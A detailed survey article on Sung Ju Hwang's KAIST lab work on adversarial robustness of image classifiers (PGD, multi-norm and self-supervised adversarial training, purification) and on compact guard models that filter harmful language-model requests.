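# Sung Ju Hwang's research at KAIST on adversarial robustness and safe generation

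## Hwang's lab, adversarial examples and meta-learned defences, 2018 to 2021

Sung Ju Hwang leads the Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (MLAI) lab at KAIST, a university in South Korea. Hwang completed a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2013, spent a year at Disney Research in Pittsburgh, and joined the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) as an assistant professor in August 2014. Hwang moved to KAIST in January 2018 and received an endowed chair in March 2022, according to Hwang's KAIST profile. A separate KAIST page lists Hwang in the Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI. The profile gives four research interests: self-evolving AI, AI for scientific discovery, on-device learning, and "safe and secure learning", which covers uncertainty estimates, robustness to shifts in the data and defence against attacks. Hwang also has a company, DeepAuto.

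Safety work makes up a minority of the lab's output. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists 155 publications by Hwang, on subjects from drug discovery to video generation. None of the titles from 2018 or 2019 mentions attacks on models. The robustness papers begin in 2020, and among the first are Meta Dropout and RoCL, which trains robust models without labels. In 2021 the lab published a noise generator for defence against several kinds of attack. Meta Dropout and the noise generator both train a small network to produce noise, and judge the noise by how well a classifier learns from it.

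### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For an image classifier, the change δ adds a small amount to each pixel value, often too small for a person to notice. Researchers cap the size of δ at a perturbation budget ε, and which changes the cap allows depends on how they measure size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

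These measures permit very different attacks. A colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker shift every value by about 3% of its range, for a total change of about 96. A common ℓ1 budget allows a total change of only 12, but the attacker may concentrate it on a dozen values and raise each from 0 to 1. The common ℓ2 budget of 0.5 permits attacks between these two kinds.

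Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to find such a change. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

x(t+1) = Proj[ x(t) + v(t) ], where v(t) maximises vᵀ∇L(f(x(t)), y) over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ α

Here L is the loss of the classifier f on the true label y, α is the step size, and Proj moves the result back to the nearest point within ε of the original image. For ℓ∞, the best step moves each value in the direction of its gradient's sign. For ℓ2, it follows the gradient, scaled to length α. For ℓ1, it changes only one value, which is slow, so practical ℓ1 attacks change a group of values with the largest gradients.

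Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging change to each training image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the classifier's weights θ to classify the changed image correctly. Each batch requires a new multi-step attack, so adversarial training takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

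### Defences that hide their gradients

PGD is a white-box attack, so the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs and must learn from repeated queries. The difference matters because some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, which researchers call gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. If the gradient is close to zero or points in a random direction, PGD fails and the model scores well, but an attack that needs no gradient can still find the adversarial examples.

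In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) used an ℓ1 budget of 12 to attack a defence that Xiao and colleagues had published in 2020. The defence's accuracy was 79.4% on clean inputs and stayed above 72% under three white-box attacks. Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random square patches and keeps those that raise the loss, cut accuracy to 20.2%.

AutoAttack, which the same two researchers introduced in 2020, applies this lesson in a routine test. It combines two forms of PGD that set their own step size, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack. The user has nothing to tune, so poor tuning can't make the test too weak. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that, in the first results, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one of 49 published defences.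 The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that even a score under AutoAttack is only an upper bound, since a stronger attack may exist.

### Meta-learning and Meta Dropout

Meta-learning trains one part of a system so that another part learns better. The common template, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), works on many small tasks, each with its own training and test examples. An inner update adapts the weights to one task:

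θ* = θ − α∇L_train(θ)

An outer update then adjusts the starting weights θ to reduce L_test(θ*), the test loss after the inner step. Because θ* depends on θ, the outer update backpropagates through the inner step.

*Meta Dropout* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Hwang's lab that appeared at ICLR in 2020, adds a noise generator with its own weights φ to a classifier with weights θ. At each layer, the generator takes the features of the layer below and outputs a mean for each feature. It adds Gaussian noise to the mean, applies a function that keeps the value positive, and multiplies the layer's features by the result. The inner update trains only θ, using these noisy features. The outer update trains both θ and φ to lower the loss on the task's test examples, with the Gaussian noise switched off. The generator therefore learns which distortions of a training image help the classifier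 on unseen images.

Meta Dropout was designed mainly to improve accuracy from very few examples, and the gains were modest. With one example per class, it raised MAML's accuracy from 95.23% to 96.63% on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, and from 49.58% to 51.93% on miniImageNet, a set of photographs. The robustness result was a by-product. When Lee and colleagues ran 200 steps of PGD under each of the three norms, Meta Dropout held up better on Omniglot than plain MAML and other noise-based methods, although neither of its updates had used adversarial examples. The gap was smaller on miniImageNet, and they called for more research into why. The tests used only PGD, so they cannot rule out gradient masking. The results did suggest that learned noise might help against several norms at once, and the lab pursued that idea directly.

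### One generator for several attacks

A model trained against attacks in one norm often remains vulnerable to attacks in another. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) trained a network against ℓ∞ attacks alone, and it kept 52.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack but only 9.1% under ℓ1 attack. They attribute the gap to how different the two kinds of perturbation look, since training on faint changes everywhere teaches a model little about large changes in a few places. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) offers some support. Against transformer models trained on ℓ∞ attacks, the study's strong ℓ1 attack kept less than 95% of its success under every tested cap on the change to a single value. A weaker ℓ1 attack kept at least 95% under one or more of the caps, so the pattern depends partly on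 the attack.

By 2020 other groups had methods for defending against attacks in several norms. Tramèr and Boneh ran all three attacks on every training image, then trained on either the strongest attack or the average over all three. Maini, Wong and Kolter's multi steepest descent (MSD) tried a step in each norm at every stage of PGD and kept the one that raised the loss most. Both approaches multiply the computation needed for adversarial training, which is already high. In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020, published at ICML 2021), Madaan, Shin and Hwang tried to match these methods with less computation.

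Their method, stochastic adversarial training, saves computation by running only one attack type on each batch, chosen at random with equal probability. Over many batches the classifier is trained on every type, and adding another type to the set does not increase the number of attacks run per batch.

The noise generator is a small convolutional network g with weights φ. It takes a clean image x and random numbers z and outputs a perturbation, which the method projects back into the budget of the sampled attack:

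x_aug = Proj[ x + g_φ(z, x) ]

Each training step then runs as follows.

1. Sample an attack type and use it to make adversarial versions x_adv of the batch.
2. Make the noisy images x_aug with the current generator.
3. Take a temporary step of the classifier on the noisy images: θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; x_aug, y).
4. Update the generator so that this temporary classifier does better on the adversarial images: φ ← φ − α∇_φ L(θ′; x_adv, y).
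5. Make new noisy images with the updated generator, discard θ′, and update the real classifier θ.

The temporary step corresponds to MAML's inner update, and the generator's step corresponds to the outer update. The noise only has to make a classifier that trains on it more robust to attacks, and need not resemble any attack itself. The method uses a single inner step because a full inner training run for every change to the generator would take far too much computation.

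The real update in step 5 minimises the ordinary loss on the adversarial images plus β times a consistency loss. The classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the method compares these outputs for the clean, adversarial and noisy versions of the same image. With M as their average,

L_ac = ⅓ [ KL(p_clean‖M) + KL(p_adv‖M) + KL(p_aug‖M) ]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The loss reaches zero only when all three outputs are identical. The authors set β to 12. Higher values raised worst-case accuracy by about 5 points and cost about 3 points of clean accuracy.

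### Accuracy and training time

Madaan and colleagues tested the method, MNG-AC for short, on CIFAR-10, the house-number images of SVHN, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They used AutoAttack and several other attacks under ℓ∞ and ℓ2. AutoAttack had no ℓ1 version when they began, so they used older attacks for ℓ1. On CIFAR-10 the perturbation budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞, 128/255 for ℓ2 and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for ℓ1. In the table, "worst" counts an image as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it.

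| Training method (CIFAR-10) | Clean % | ℓ∞ % | ℓ1 % | ℓ2 % | Worst % | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks only | 86.8 | 44.9 | 26.2 | 55.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| ℓ1 attacks only | 93.3 | 0.0 | 80.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| ℓ2 attacks only | 89.4 | 28.8 | 54.2 | 65.8 | 28.6 | 3.7 |
| Average of three attacks | 86.0 | 34.1 | 61.3 | 65.7 | 34.1 | 16.9 |
| Strongest of three attacks | 84.2 | 39.9 | 57.9 | 64.5 | 39.7 | 16.3 |
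| MSD | 82.7 | 43.5 | 54.3 | 63.1 | 42.7 | 16.7 |
| MNG-AC | 81.7 | 41.4 | 65.4 | 65.2 | 41.4 | 8.4 |

MNG-AC took half the training time of the other multi-norm methods and had the highest average accuracy over the three norms, 57.2% against 54.1% for the next best. Its results were weaker on worst-case accuracy, which matters more if an attacker can choose the attack. MSD was ahead on CIFAR-10. On SVHN the two were nearly level, at 34.2% and 34.1%, though MNG-AC had much higher clean accuracy (92.6% against 81.8%). On Tiny-ImageNet MNG-AC reached 28.1% in 13.2 hours, while plain ℓ∞ training reached 29.4% in 4.3 hours.

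An ablation also measured how much each part of the method contributed. On CIFAR-10, sampling alone gave 35.0% worst-case accuracy. Adding the consistency loss, with random noise in place of the generator, raised it to 40.6%, and using the meta-learned generator raised it to 41.4%. The corresponding figures on SVHN were 26.2%, 31.1% and 34.2%. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 therefore came from the consistency loss, and the generator added less than a point there and about three points on SVHN.

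Because sampling took little compute, it was practical to add another type of attack. MNG-AC scored 52.4% on CIFAR-10 against spatial attacks, which move or rotate the image, without having trained on them. This was slightly below the best competing method. It scored 68.9% when the sampled set included spatial attacks.

### Stronger tests and later work

Croce and Hein tested the method twice. In *Mind the Box* they extended AutoAttack to the ℓ1 norm, where earlier attacks had ignored the restriction of pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. At a budget of 12, MNG-AC fell slightly, from a reported 55.0% to 51.9%, while the model that Maini and colleagues had trained with MSD fell from 53.0% to 46.5%. At a budget of 8, close to the one in the table above, Croce and Hein measured 60.6% for MNG-AC. The method had no serious gradient masking. They also trained a model against ℓ1 attacks alone,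 which reached 60.3% at a budget of 12. Madaan and colleagues called this comparison unfair because their own model had to defend against three norms.

The second test was less favourable to MNG-AC. For their fine-tuning paper (ICML 2022), Croce and Hein retrained MNG-AC on CIFAR-10 with its original code and an ℓ1 budget of 12. Its worst-case accuracy was 43.3%. Randomly sampling one attack type per batch, the part of MNG-AC that needs the least compute, reached 45.7% on its own and took 925 seconds per pass over the data, against 1,500 for MNG-AC. MSD reached 46.9% in 1,554 seconds, so MNG-AC had also lost most of its time saving over MSD.

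This does not show that the generator does harm, because Croce and Hein gave the sampling method a stronger attack to train on and a loss called TRADES, which penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, much as the consistency loss does. On a smaller network, without TRADES, sampling trailed the strongest-of-three method by 3.6 points. It seems that agreement between clean and attacked outputs helps, and that a good training recipe can produce it without a meta-learned generator.

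Croce and Hein then used geometry to reduce the computation needed for training. For a linear classifier, robustness to the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets implies robustness everywhere in their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains both. With budgets of 12 and 8/255, that hull contains an ℓ2 ball of radius about 0.62, larger than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so training can omit ℓ2 attacks. In their tests, the prediction also held approximately for deep networks, which are not linear. Three passes of this training raised the worst-case accuracy of a large ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 model from 8.1% to 51.2%, the best reported at the time.

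Defence against several attack types was still an unsolved problem in 2025 and 2026. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) reduce correlations between a network's weights during adversarial training and test against attacks in several norms. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) still finds lower robust accuracy when the attacks span all three norms, on both MNIST digits and CIFAR-10. Attacks outside these norms make defence even harder. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports accuracy under 12 attacks, including warped images, shifted colours and artificial snow. A model trained on ℓ∞ attacks had 58.4% accuracy against those attacks but only 13.2% against the worst of the 12. Using the paper's regulariser during that initial training raised the worst-case accuracy to at most 16.0%.

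## Robust training without labels, 2020 to 2023

Supervised adversarial training, including the lab's multi-attack noise generator, needs a class label for every training image because its attacks raise the loss on the correct class. Labels are expensive, while unlabelled images are plentiful. In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) proposed a way to train a robust network before any labels are available. In their method, robust contrastive learning (RoCL), the attack is designed to make the model mistake one image for another. They reported robustness close to that of supervised training, but it was considerably lower in stronger tests over the next two years.

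### Contrastive learning

RoCL builds on SimCLR, a widely used form of contrastive learning. SimCLR alters each image twice at random, for example by cropping it, flipping it or shifting its colours. An encoder network turns each altered view into features, and a small second network, the projector, compresses these into a vector z of 128 numbers. Two views of the same image are a positive pair, and views of other images in the batch are negatives. The loss for one view is

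L_con = −log [ exp(sim(z, z_pos)/τ) / ( exp(sim(z, z_pos)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(z, z_neg)/τ) ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, between −1 and 1, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is low when a view lies close to its positive and far from the negatives.

Suppose τ is 0.5, the value RoCL uses, and a view has a similarity of 0.9 to its positive and 0.1 to each of two negatives. The positive contributes exp(1.8) ≈ 6.05 and each negative exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22, so the loss is −log(6.05/8.49) ≈ 0.34. An attacker then changes the pixels until the similarity to the positive falls to 0.3 and the similarity to one of the negatives rises to 0.7. The loss rises to −log(1.82/7.10) ≈ 1.36, and the view is now more similar to a different image than to another view of its own image.

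### How RoCL trains an encoder

RoCL uses this attack during training. Each step runs as follows.

1. Make two altered views, t(x) and t′(x), of every image in the batch.
2. Run seven steps of PGD on t(x), within a budget of 8/255, to raise its contrastive loss against t′(x) and the negatives. The result is the adversarial view t(x)_adv.
3. Compute the contrastive loss for t(x) with two positives, t′(x) and t(x)_adv. Both appear in the numerator as a sum.
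4. Add λ times an ordinary contrastive loss that takes t(x)_adv as the starting view and t′(x) as its positive.
5. Update the encoder and projector to lower the total.

The submitted paper gave no reason for the λ term, but one may be that the sum in step 3 can keep the loss low when only one positive is close to t(x). For example, if t(x) has a similarity of 0.9 to the other clean view, 0.3 to the adversarial view and 0.1 to each of two negatives, the loss is only about 0.27. The λ term measures the adversarial view's distance directly. Its weight is only 1/256, but the choice of clean view in the term affected robustness. In shorter training runs, robust accuracy was 36.71% when the term compared the adversarial view with t′(x), and 29.97% when it used t(x), the view from which the attack had started.

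The trained encoder produces features that distinguish images but doesn't assign the images to classes, so Kim and colleagues discarded the projector, froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its features. Linear evaluation trains this classifier on clean images and their labels. They also introduced robust linear evaluation, which trains it on adversarial images that are themselves made using labels. A full run of 1,000 passes over the data took 41.7 hours on two consumer graphics cards.

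### The reported results

The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common small image network. The robust models were all trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, so the ℓ2 and ℓ1 columns measure robustness to attacks not used in training. TRADES is a supervised method based on the loss of the same name.

| Method | Clean % | ℓ∞, 8/255 % | ℓ2, 0.5 % | ℓ1, 12 % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.25 | 0.63 | 2.08 | 25.76 |
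| Supervised adversarial training | 81.63 | 44.50 | 59.26 | 55.74 |
| TRADES | 77.03 | 48.01 | 57.93 | 53.79 |
| RoCL, linear evaluation | 83.71 | 40.27 | 63.82 | 76.17 |
| RoCL, robust linear evaluation | 80.43 | 47.69 | 66.19 | 75.05 |

Against ℓ∞ attacks, RoCL with an ordinary linear classifier scored about four percentage points below supervised adversarial training and about eight below TRADES. With an adversarially trained classifier, it nearly matched TRADES. On the larger ResNet-50, however, RoCL reached 45.33% and TRADES 53.49%.

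RoCL's large lead on unseen attacks is harder to trust. An ordinary classifier with no defence kept 28.47% accuracy under the ℓ1 attack at a budget of 7.84, which suggests that the attack was weak. Supervised adversarial training kept 66.74% at that budget, whereas the ℓ∞-trained model that Madaan and colleagues tested kept only 26.2%. The ℓ2 results are also odd. Doubling the budget from 0.25 to 0.5 cut the accuracy of supervised adversarial training by 13 points but RoCL's by less than three, and RoCL was behind at the smaller budget. Gradient masking is one possible cause of RoCL's small drop.

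For the black-box test, Kim and colleagues made adversarial images against one supervised model and tested the other models on them. RoCL correctly classified 66.76% of the images made against the adversarially trained model, compared with 60.73% for TRADES. On images made against TRADES, RoCL and supervised adversarial training were nearly equal, at 77.33% and 77.48%.

They also tested whether the robust features transferred to a new dataset. An encoder trained with RoCL on CIFAR-10 and given a new linear classifier for CIFAR-100 reached 45.84% clean and 15.33% robust accuracy. An earlier supervised transfer method, which used a larger network, had reached 41.59% and 11.63%. When transferring from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, RoCL's lead in robust accuracy was less than one percentage point.

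### What the reviewers objected to

NeurIPS accepted the RoCL paper in 2020 and published its four reviews. The reviewers liked the idea and considered it new, but one pointed out that "without any labels" was too strong, since the linear classifier still needs labels. It is more accurate to say that RoCL learns robust features without labels.

Two reviewers found claims that went further than the results. One was that RoCL outperformed supervised adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks, which was true only of robust linear evaluation on ResNet-18. Another was that RoCL had a general advantage against black-box attacks, although it was slightly behind on the adversarial images made against TRADES. A third reviewer questioned linear evaluation itself, arguing that robustness matters for a particular task, so fine-tuning the whole network for that task would be a more sensible test.

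The most serious technical objection concerned an optional step called transformation-smoothed inference. It classifies about 30 randomly altered copies of an image and takes the most common answer, which raised RoCL's robust accuracy from 40.27% to 52.58%. One reviewer warned that the randomness might only be hiding the gradient, and asked for an attack that averages the gradient over many random alterations. Kim and colleagues added this attack to the final version. Accuracy with smoothing fell to 33.24%, so smoothing had given no protection against an attacker who knew about it.

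The final version also moved the algorithm and the λ term from the supplement into the main text. Two reviewers, one of whom had recommended rejection, raised their scores to 6 after the authors' response. The NeurIPS meta-review rated the paper a "solid poster".

### Re-tests with AutoAttack

The original robustness figures came mainly from PGD. In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran AutoAttack on RoCL and a supervised model under the same conditions. They also tested ACL, another adversarial contrastive method from 2020, and their own successor, AdvCL. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with ResNet-18. For the last column, they started from the pretrained network and adversarially trained all its weights with labels.

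| Pretraining | Clean %, linear | PGD %, linear | AutoAttack %, linear | AutoAttack %, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 79.77 | 44.40 | 42.22 | 46.19 |
| RoCL | 79.90 | 39.54 | 28.38 | 47.88 |
| ACL | 77.88 | 42.87 | 39.13 | 49.27 |
| AdvCL | 80.85 | 50.45 | 42.57 | 49.77 |

The supervised model's accuracy was about two points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while RoCL's was 11 points lower. The gap between them widened from five points to nearly 14.

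Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022) reproduced the first result in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*. Their PGD figure for robust linear evaluation was 47.82%, close to the original 47.69%. The same setup scored 31.81% under AutoAttack. RoCL scored 24.11% with an ordinary linear classifier and 46.69% after full adversarial fine-tuning. Part of the difference came from the effort put into the attack, since restarting PGD five times reduced the linear classifier's accuracy from 38.98% to 32.47%.

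RoCL therefore does not match supervised training when the encoder is frozen, the only version in which the robust features come from unlabelled data alone. It does match supervised training after full fine-tuning, but that requires a label for every image used. RoCL's remaining benefit is as a starting point for supervised training, where Fan and colleagues measured a gain of 1.7 points over supervised pretraining, though this gain depends on the data. When they moved the CIFAR-10 models to STL-10, a dataset of similar objects, RoCL scored 29.40% under AutoAttack after full fine-tuning, compared with 33.10% for the supervised model.

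Other work supports the view that contrastive encoders benefit from labels later. In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) found that full adversarial fine-tuning greatly improved these encoders but made little difference to networks already trained with labels. After fine-tuning, the contrastive networks were the most robust of those compared. Fine-tuning also made the networks' features for clean and attacked images more alike, especially in the last layers.

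### Why the frozen encoder was weak

AdvCL's changes to training help explain RoCL's weakness. RoCL attacks an altered view, which may be a small crop with distorted colours, but at test time the attacker changes the whole, unaltered image. Fan and colleagues attacked the original image and used the result as a third view beside the two altered ones. In their ablation, this raised a linear classifier's accuracy under PGD attack to 50.19%, from at most 43.51% for versions that attacked altered views.

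AdvCL also added a view containing only the image's high-frequency detail, such as edges and texture, which had a much smaller effect. The other main change was to create substitute labels by using a separately pretrained network to sort the images into clusters. AdvCL then trained adversarially on cluster membership alongside the contrastive loss. Removing the clusters lowered PGD accuracy from 50.45% to 48.89%. AdvCL reached the supervised model's AutoAttack score with a frozen encoder and no human labels in pretraining, although its best version used a clustering network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

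Yu and colleagues blamed a conflict in the loss. A successful attack moves a view towards a different image. RoCL then pulls the clean view towards this adversarial view, but also pushes the clean view away from that other image. Their method moves the clean view less than the adversarial one, and pushes adversarial views away from other images more strongly. It raised RoCL's accuracy under PGD attacks with a linear classifier from 38.98% to 42.96%. The benefit was much less clear under AutoAttack, where accuracy fell from 31.81% to 30.37% with an adversarially trained linear classifier and rose from 46.69% to 47.05% after full fine-tuning.

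### The lab's revision with targeted attacks

Hwang's lab returned to the problem in *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2022), published at NeurIPS in 2023. The paper looked mainly at newer methods such as SimSiam and BYOL, which use positive pairs but no negative pairs and so don't need large batches. Adding adversarial training to these methods had worked badly. Accuracy under PGD attacks was 32.28% for SimSiam and 16.20% for BYOL, compared with 42.89% for RoCL in the same tests.

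They argue that an attack without negatives has no useful direction, because pushing a view away from its positive in any direction is enough. The resulting images tend to stay far from class boundaries, so training on them teaches the model little about where those boundaries should lie. They also derive, for a simplified linear model with two classes, that attacks without negatives produce smaller perturbations.

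The proposed method, TARO, chooses a target image for each attack. It scores the other images in the batch on how similar their features are to those of the image being attacked and how uncertain the model is about them. PGD then moves the image towards the highest-scoring candidate, and training pulls the attacked views back towards the clean one. TARO uses no labels, but about a third of the targets it chose for aeroplane images were ships or birds, the classes that a supervised model most often confused with aeroplanes. Choosing targets added less than 5% to training time.

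With TARO, SimSiam's accuracy rose from 32.28% to 44.71% under PGD and from 24.41% to 36.39% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy also rose by about three points. Most of the gain came from having any target at all, since random targets already gave 42.85% under PGD. Scoring targets by similarity alone gave 36.12% under AutoAttack, and adding uncertainty to the score raised this by only 0.27 points.

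The effect on RoCL was small. PGD accuracy rose from 42.89% to 45.37%, but AutoAttack accuracy only from 27.19% to 27.95%. ACL's score fell from 35.97% to 35.81%. This fits the proposed explanation, because contrastive attacks already have negatives to move towards. A weak attack direction was therefore probably not the main reason for RoCL's low AutoAttack score. SimSiam with TARO became the more robust of the lab's two label-free options, but it remained below the 42.22% that Fan and colleagues had measured for supervised training.

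### Cleaning the input instead

The lab also tried a defence that leaves the classifier unchanged. In *Adversarial Purification with Score-Based Generative Models* (ICML 2021), Yoon, Hwang and Lee trained a separate network to estimate the score, the direction in which a small change makes an image more probable under the training data. The network learns this by removing noise added to clean images. At test time, the method adds random noise to the input to mask any adversarial perturbation, then takes several steps along the score to recover a natural-looking image. It repeats this with different noise and averages the classifier's outputs.

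Purification needs no attacks during training, so in principle it isn't tied to one norm. But it is hard to test because an attacker must find a gradient through many random steps. Yoon and colleagues reported about 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack designed to do this. Croce, Gowal and colleagues reduced this to about 34% with a stronger attack in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022).

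Supervised adversarial training has since produced much better results. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, using a very large network and many synthetic training images. MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features, raised that to 75.28%, the highest on the RobustBench leaderboard for this test in 2025.

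## Filters for harmful requests and safer generative models, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the lab's safety work turned to language models, where an attacker may simply ask for something harmful. A guard model is a separate classifier that reads a request, or a request and its answer, and estimates the probability that the text is harmful. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the exchange. Like purification, and unlike adversarial training, a guard leaves the weights of the model it protects unchanged. Hwang's lab has published two methods that reduce the computation guard models need, HarmAug and SafeRoute. It also helped build HoliSafe, a safety dataset for models that read images as well as text.

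### What a guard costs and how to score it

The guard checks every request, including harmless ones, so each request takes more computation and the user has to wait for the verdict. Many open guards are language models with seven or eight billion parameters. In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) measured peak memory use of 28.8 GB for Llama-Guard-3, Meta's guard with eight billion parameters. Phones at the time had 6 to 12 GB, and a single app could use only a small part of that. Recent guards often write out a chain of reasoning before each verdict, as Na (2026) notes in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, and this lengthens the wait.

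The usual score for a guard is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 requests in a test are harmful, and a guard flags 90 requests, of which 72 are harmful. Its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.72 and its F1 is about 0.76.

F1 measures the guard's performance at one threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) covers all thresholds, so it measures how well the guard ranks harmful items above harmless ones. A guard can rank items well and still have a mediocre F1 if its threshold is poorly chosen.

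### HarmAug: training a small guard from a large one

Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". HarmAug, published at ICLR 2025, distils Llama-Guard-3 into DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier with 435 million parameters, about 5% of the teacher's size. The labelled training set, WildGuardMix, covered too few kinds of harmful request, so a student trained on it alone handled new kinds less well.

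Lee and colleagues therefore added synthetic examples in four steps.

1. A small language model writes 100,000 new harmful requests.
2. Other language models write a refusal and a harmful answer to each request. A third copy of the request has an empty answer, so that the student also learns to judge requests alone.
3. The teacher labels each of the three pairs as harmful if it gives a probability above 0.5.
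4. The student trains on the synthetic pairs and WildGuardMix together.

For each pair, the student minimises

L = (1 − λ) · KL(p‖q) + λ · [ −c log q₁ − (1 − c) log(1 − q₁) ]

where p and q are the output distributions of the teacher and the student, q₁ is the student's probability of harm, and c is the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher, and the second pulls it towards the label. Both had equal weight (λ = 0.5). On WildGuardMix the label comes with the dataset, so it can correct a mistake by the teacher. On the synthetic pairs the teacher also supplies the label, so nothing in the loss corrects it.

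The table compares the student with larger guards and with students trained on other data. OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat contain requests only, while HarmBench and WildGuardMix include answers. The last two columns show averages over all four benchmarks.

| Guard | Parameters | OpenAI Moderation F1 | ToxicChat F1 | HarmBench F1 | WildGuardMix F1 | Mean F1 | Mean AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
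| Llama-Guard-3 (teacher) | 8B | 0.806 | 0.486 | 0.855 | 0.685 | 0.708 | 0.772 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 0.727 | 0.655 | 0.860 | 0.750 | 0.748 | not available |
| Aegis-Guard | 7B | 0.698 | 0.669 | 0.781 | 0.669 | 0.704 | 0.789 |
| Student, no added data | 435M | 0.709 | 0.612 | 0.838 | 0.751 | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| Student, random word edits | 435M | 0.686 | 0.596 | 0.843 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.816 |
| Student, HarmAug | 435M | 0.724 | 0.628 | 0.833 | 0.758 | 0.736 | 0.836 |

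The HarmAug student had the highest mean AUPRC of any guard tested and the second-highest mean F1, after WildGuard. Even without synthetic data, however, the student had a higher mean F1 than its teacher. The synthetic examples added 0.040 to mean AUPRC but only 0.008 to mean F1, which is about as much as F1 varied between training runs. Nearly all the improvement in AUPRC came from the two benchmarks that contain only requests, while AUPRC on WildGuardMix fell from 0.834 to 0.827. HarmAug therefore mainly improved how the student ranked requests from outside its original training set, and a better threshold might turn more of that improvement into a higher F1.

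On the WildGuardMix test set, the 435-million-parameter student took 43 microseconds per token, compared with 173 for the teacher, and the whole run cost $0.022 instead of $0.083 on a rented graphics card. Peak memory fell to 3.4 GB, which is still a lot for a phone. A 71-million-parameter student used only about 3% of the teacher's memory, but its mean F1 was 0.644. Developers also run guards repeatedly when they test a language model before release, and using the larger student shortened one such test from more than 17 hours to about nine.

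In the ablations, removing the empty answers lowered mean AUPRC the most, from 0.836 to 0.763. Of the six models tried for writing the requests, the smallest, with two billion parameters, gave the best result, while the other five gave a mean AUPRC between 0.812 and 0.822. Adding synthetic data improved results up to 100,000 requests, but the gains shrank, perhaps because the model wrote each request without seeing the earlier ones and began to repeat itself. The student also learned better from the teacher's yes-or-no labels than from softened probabilities.

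### SafeRoute: using the large guard only where it helps

HarmAug replaces the large guard. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) keep both guards and add a router, a small classifier that selects which guard to use for each input. They had noticed that the large guard corrects the small one on only a few inputs. In one example, a user asks how to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. Llama-Guard-3-1B, with one billion parameters, wrongly marked the exchange as harmful, while the eight-billion-parameter version classified it as safe.

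On the WildGuardMix test set, the small guard had an F1 of 0.6702 and the large guard 0.7054. An ideal router between them, called the Oracle, reached 0.8101 while using the large guard's verdict on only 5.09% of inputs. The Oracle beats the large guard because it keeps the small guard's answer wherever the small guard is right and the large one is wrong. It requires the correct answers in advance, so it can't be used in practice and only shows the best a router could do.

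To train the router, Lee and colleagues ran both guards on WildGuardMix's training examples. An example is labeled 1 if the large guard is right and the small guard is wrong. Every other example is labeled 0, including those both guards get wrong, because using the large guard there would add computation without correcting anything. Since few examples are labeled 1, Lee and colleagues had a language model write seven paraphrases of each training example, then labeled each paraphrase by running both guards on it.

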